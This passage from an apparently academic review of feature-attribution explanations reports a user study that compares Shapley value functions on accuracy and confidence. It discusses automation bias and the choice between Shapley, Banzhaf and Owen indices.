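| Uniform random values | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 86% |
| Values from random cases (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 80% |
| Values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 82% |
| Values from similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 63% |
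| Values that would change the prediction | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 53% |
| Values from cases with chosen outputs | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 90% |

No variant reliably changed accuracy, but several made participants more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, in which people rely on a system more than its help justifies. They also found that common quality measures did not predict which explanations people would find clear. Participants were less confident when explanations concentrated on few features, although designers often assume such explanations are easier to use.

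The accuracy estimates are imprecise. For the variant that scored 1.19, the data are compatible with odds from a fifth lower to about three quarters higher, so a useful improvement remains possible. Approximation error may also have contributed to the differences between variants, although Oliveira e Silva and colleagues attribute them to the value functions instead. The two variants that raised confidence most were also the two whose networks most often picked the wrong top feature.

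The audit varied the value function but not the index, and neither Huang and colleagues nor Naudot and colleagues showed users their scores. None of these studies therefore tests whether people decide better with Shapley, Banzhaf or Owen values. The audit gives little reason to expect the choice of index to have a large effect on decisions about single cases, particularly where two indices give the same top features. It is less informative about choices such as which data supplier to drop, where the size of a group's score matters as well as its rank.
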